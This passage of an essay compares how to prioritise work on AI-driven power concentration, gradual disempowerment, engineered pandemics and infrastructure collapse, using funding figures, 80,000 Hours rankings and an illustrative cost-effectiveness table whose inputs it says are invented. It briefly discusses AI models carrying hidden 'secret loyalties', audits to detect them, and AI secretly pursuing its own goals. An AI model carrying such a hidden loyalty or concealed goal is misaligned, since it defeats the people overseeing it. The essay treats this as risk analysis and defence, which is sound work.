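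A high upper figure therefore needs a supporting argument. The argument for power concentration is fairly good, because coups are common in history and AI could remove several things that have made them fail or fade. The argument for gradual disempowerment is coherent but depends on more steps that nobody has observed, including owners and leaders failing to protect themselves. Infrastructure collapse also lacks an estimate, but engineers have restored power after every large blackout so far, which is a reason to keep its upper figure low.

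Pandemic risk is also less well measured than it looks. The trials, tests and forecasts mostly address whether someone could start an epidemic. The two groups in the tournament differed by a factor of 84 in their estimates of the chance that an epidemic would end humanity, and no later study of AI and biology has tried to settle which was right.

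## Where would extra effort reduce the most risk?

People deciding what to work on or fund need to know how much risk their own contribution would remove. The most likely catastrophe is a poor choice for a new researcher if nobody knows how to prevent it, and so is the most severe one if thousands of capable people are already working on it. A less likely danger can be a better choice if there are cheap precautions that nobody has taken yet.

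80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, compares problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness: how much is at stake, how much of the problem extra work would solve, and how little work people are already doing. The essay *Against neglectedness* sets these out as fractions:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
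- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

If you multiply the three, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. The table shows this calculation for two pathways. The figures in its first three rows are invented, and the last two rows follow from them.

| | Engineered pandemics | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe | 2% | 1% |
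| Present spending per year | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Share of the risk that doubling the spending would remove | 20% | 2% |
| Increase in spending from an extra $10 million | 1% | 50% |
| Risk that the extra $10 million would remove | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

For pandemics, the last figure is 2% × 20% × 1%, or 0.004 percentage points. The money reduces risk two and a half times as much when spent on power concentration, because so few people are spending anything on it, even though a pandemic catastrophe is more likely here and much easier to prevent.

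If the chance of catastrophic power concentration is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the extra $10 million would reduce it by only 0.001 percentage points, and spending the money on pandemics would reduce risk four times as much. A tenfold error is quite possible, given that two groups of forecasters differed by a factor of 84 in their estimates of the chance that disease would nearly wipe out humanity.

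The other inputs are no more certain. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, which might be 10 percent or more for an easy problem and 1 percent for a hard one. Nobody has tested the effect of doubling the effort against gradual disempowerment, so any figure for its tractability is a guess.

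How neglected power concentration is depends on whose work counts. Many judges, officials and academics try to stop people from gaining too much power, but 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on the extreme, AI-driven version. Counting the larger group makes the problem less neglected, but it also requires a higher figure for tractability, since doubling the number of judges would do more than doubling a few dozen researchers. Combining the small headcount with the higher tractability figure would make the problem look far more promising than it is.

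*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. A field can be empty because nobody has had a good idea, in which case an extra person would achieve little. The formula accounts for this with a low tractability score, but people who treat an empty field as a good sign in itself will overlook this problem.

### Published rankings

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours ranked power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third, according to Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026). A group called "emerging challenges", which includes gradual disempowerment, came fourth. In June the 80,000 Hours website still listed the same three problems first and treated gradual disempowerment as emerging. It had no separate entry for infrastructure collapse.

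80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes the top three as "nearly tied", so their order matters little. It adds that the right person might do even more good by pioneering work on an emerging issue such as gradual disempowerment.

In 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs to the top of its list of problems. The new entry replaced "risks of stable totalitarianism", which had been listed as an emerging challenge, to focus on the scenarios 80,000 Hours considered most likely to be severe and urgent. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, it wrote that the issue was so neglected that it might deserve new people even more than AI takeover did, but that it might prove less pressing once more people had studied it.

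The list ranks problems by how much good an additional person could do, so second place does not mean that 80,000 Hours thinks a permanent tyranny is more likely than a pandemic. The ranking is also not independent support for the research on coups, because 80,000 Hours takes advice from Forethought, which did much of that research. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar called her profile of power concentration an interim overview. She said that researchers still did not understand how much deliberate power grabs mattered compared with gradual disempowerment.

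In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a different list of five kinds of risk. They include AI systems with goals that nobody intended and small groups using AI for biological or cyber attacks, a category that covers the deliberate routes to both a pandemic and infrastructure collapse. He also discusses the use of AI to seize power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he also warns of massive job losses, which is where the economic part of gradual disempowerment would begin. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

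The International AI Safety Report 2026, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence on the dangers of AI without ranking them. It has sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy, but no separate section on power concentration. The autonomy section is mostly about whether people who rely on AI still think for themselves, a much narrower worry than humanity losing control of its governments.

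### Who is working on what?

Estimates of pandemic spending vary with what they include. 80,000 Hours estimates in its list that preventing engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year. Its guide puts philanthropic spending on pandemic prevention at $1 billion and total spending against the worst pandemics at probably under $10 billion.

Far less money goes to preventing AI-driven power concentration. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though some private funding was also available.

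There appear to be no comparable figures for gradual disempowerment or for AI-caused infrastructure collapse. This gap is less worrying for infrastructure, because utilities lose money in every outage and already pay to prevent outages. Companies have no similar incentive to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a possible loss of human influence by 2050 doesn't cost them money now.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety work, up from a total of 400 in 2022. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) estimated that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. The two estimates evidently define the field differently. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, so a large part of the field is trying to prevent AI takeover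 rather than any of the four pathways.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) breaks down about $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to 89 organisations. About 86 percent went to work on AI, 7 percent to biosecurity, and only 0.5 percent to other global catastrophic risks, the category most likely to include plans for feeding people after infrastructure collapses. The fund used to spread its money more widely.

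These figures are going out of date quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin* predicts that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, will more than double its giving in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also plans to give much more. Its work on AI resilience focuses on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. That should help against pandemics and cyberattacks. But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, so it is poorly suited to fund checks on the power of OpenAI's leaders.

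### Which dangers do companies have to test for?

Company safety frameworks mostly cover dangers a developer can look for in a single model. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. Neither framework has a threshold for when a chief executive could seize power or when voters no longer matter.

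The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they follow the EU's AI law. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, which could include power concentration. But a company has more freedom to decide that a risk the code does not name is not serious.

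Ease of measurement explains only part of this. Economists can measure labour's share of income much more easily than engineers can tell whether an AI is secretly pursuing its own goals, yet the code lists loss of control and not loss of income. A better explanation is that the frameworks cover what a developer can test before release and fix by changing or withholding the model. Nobody can find gradual disempowerment by testing one model, because it would come from millions of separate decisions to use AI.

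That is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but it leaves nobody in charge of some dangers. A chief executive who wanted to install a secret loyalty would have authority over the staff who write the company's framework, so outsiders would have to set and enforce the rules on secret loyalties. Governments would have to deal with the loss of wages and political influence, and the absence of these losses from a safety framework is not evidence that they are less dangerous.

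### The most concrete step for each pathway

Outside auditors could reduce the risk of power concentration by checking AI systems for secret loyalties. AI companies would have to give them access, and armies could refuse to buy any system that had not passed. One team could test the audits by building secret loyalties into 20 models for another team to find. Finding 18 would be good evidence that audits catch loyalties of that kind, but weaker evidence that they catch loyalties designed by a much more capable AI.

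80,000 Hours thinks audits are harder to misuse than detailed research into how someone might seize power, which could give a would-be dictator ideas. Publicity could also start a race for power if leaders came to believe that their rivals were planning to move first. For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep power concentration in mind rather than work on it directly. Audits would not stop a president who openly demands obedience, but legislators could ban armies from buying machines that obey one person, preferably before such machines are available.

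80,000 Hours' guide says nobody has yet made a convincing proposal for addressing gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human and AI influence, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively, and building AI delegates that could represent people's interests while keeping up with other AI systems. Measurement is the most concrete of these, because statistical offices already collect data on wages and taxes. Measurement would succeed if it warned governments early enough to act, but it could backfire if an index looked reassuring while something it left out was getting worse.

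Another idea is to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. In the discussion of *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, one participant objected that full automation would presumably still arrive soon, so such AI might delay it only a little. A delay would be valuable mainly if voters used the time to secure a share of AI's profits.

To reduce the risk of engineered pandemics, governments could legally require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Regulators could then place disguised test orders and count how many suppliers filled them. The Guardian showed that this kind of test is possible in 2006, when it ordered segments of smallpox DNA by post. If regulators published the results too soon, attackers would learn which suppliers to order from. Slow or expensive screening could also drive honest laboratories to foreign suppliers that do not screen.

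Infrastructure regulators could make utilities practise running for a day without their computer networks or AI. They could record how long staff took to switch over and how many customers still had water or power. A drill might cut people off by accident, so a utility would have to start with a small area. A utility might also bring in retired engineers just for the test, which would make it look much better prepared than it was.

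Of these steps, the infrastructure drill is probably the most likely to do some good, but most of the outages it shortened would never have become existential catastrophes. Better measurement of gradual disempowerment could help prevent a permanent loss, but only if governments acted on the results, and the people who profit from AI would have reason to oppose such action.

### Three ways to choose

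The simplest rule is to put each extra dollar where it has the highest expected value. This can favour projects that will probably fail. A project with a 1 percent chance of removing a whole percentage point of existential risk is worth more, on average, than one certain to remove a thousandth of a percentage point. 80,000 Hours accepts this reasoning and lists its openness to uncertain work among the most controversial influences on its ranking. But someone can make almost any project look good by guessing a slightly higher chance of success.

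Even when the guesses are right, the best choice changes as people fund it. If each doubling of spending on a problem removes the same amount of risk, the next dollar does half as much good once spending has doubled. In the invented example, power concentration starts with a two-and-a-half-fold advantage, which disappears once spending on it rises from $20 million to $50 million. A donor with $10 million could give it all to power concentration, but one with $100 million should give most of it to pandemics.

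Spreading effort also helps us learn how tractable each pathway is. If three people spend a year on gradual disempowerment and find a promising policy, others can follow them. If they find nothing, three years of work are lost, but we still learn something about tractability. This is a strong reason to have some people work on each pathway, but a weak reason to divide them equally. One person shouldn't try to cover all four, because expertise takes years to build. 80,000 Hours thinks someone could have 100 times as much impact in a job that suits them better, which would outweigh most of the differences between pathways.

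The remaining approach is to look for measures that reduce several risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four pathways has a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A measure that cut every risk by 2 percent would lower the total by 0.08 percentage points, while one that cut a single risk by 6 percent would lower it by 0.06 points. If that single risk turned out to be only 0.1 percent, the narrow measure would remove 0.006 points and the broad one would still remove 0.062.

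Better security inside AI companies is one such measure. It would make it harder for criminals to steal a model that could help them start a pandemic or carry out a cyberattack, and for insiders to build a secret loyalty into a model. Protecting whistleblowers could expose a planned power grab or a concealed failure in safety testing.

Keeping enough trained people to run essential services without AI may be the most undervalued measure. They could restore water or electricity after a failure, refuse an illegal order, and make it practical to take decisions back from AI. But a company that pays staff it rarely needs may lose to a rival that does not, so governments would probably have to require or fund these jobs.

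It's easy to claim that a broad measure helps against every pathway, and hard to check. "Stronger institutions" would reduce all four risks, but a donor cannot buy them or tell after a year whether institutions have improved. Some measures, such as surveillance, also help against one pathway and make another worse. A broad measure therefore needs a specific account of what it would do against each danger. Security, whistleblower protection and trained staff all have one, which makes them good choices for anyone who does not trust the probability estimates.

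### People alive now and future generations

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to work on. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people and a 0.1 percent chance of one that kills all 8 billion. Each accounts for 8 million expected deaths, so someone who cares only about people alive now should give equal weight to preventing each. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should put nearly all their effort into preventing extinction, because humanity could recover from the smaller pandemic.

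The table gives one reasonable order for each view, judging only how much is at stake.

| Place | Concern mainly for people alive now | Concern mainly for the far future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineered pandemics | Power concentration |
| 2 | Infrastructure collapse | Engineered pandemics |
| 3 | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
| 4 | Gradual disempowerment | Infrastructure collapse |

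Infrastructure collapse falls two places because a long blackout could kill a great many people without preventing the survivors' descendants from rebuilding. Power concentration rises two places because a regime with loyal AI might last indefinitely. Gradual disempowerment comes last for people alive now because it could take decades and might leave them comfortable in the meantime. Someone who valued political freedom as highly as life would move power concentration and gradual disempowerment up the first column.

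These differences are large enough to reverse the worked example. Suppose a donor cares only about people alive now and thinks living under a permanent dictatorship is one-fifth as bad as dying. Power concentration's two-and-a-half-fold advantage then becomes a twofold advantage for pandemics, even though the probabilities stay the same.

AI could still be a high priority for someone who cared only about the present generation. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, without counting future generations. 80,000 Hours thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly remain its top concerns on this view if AI able to do most human work arrives by 2030. If it also stopped expecting AI to transform the world soon and gave no weight to animals, its top problem might be global health instead.
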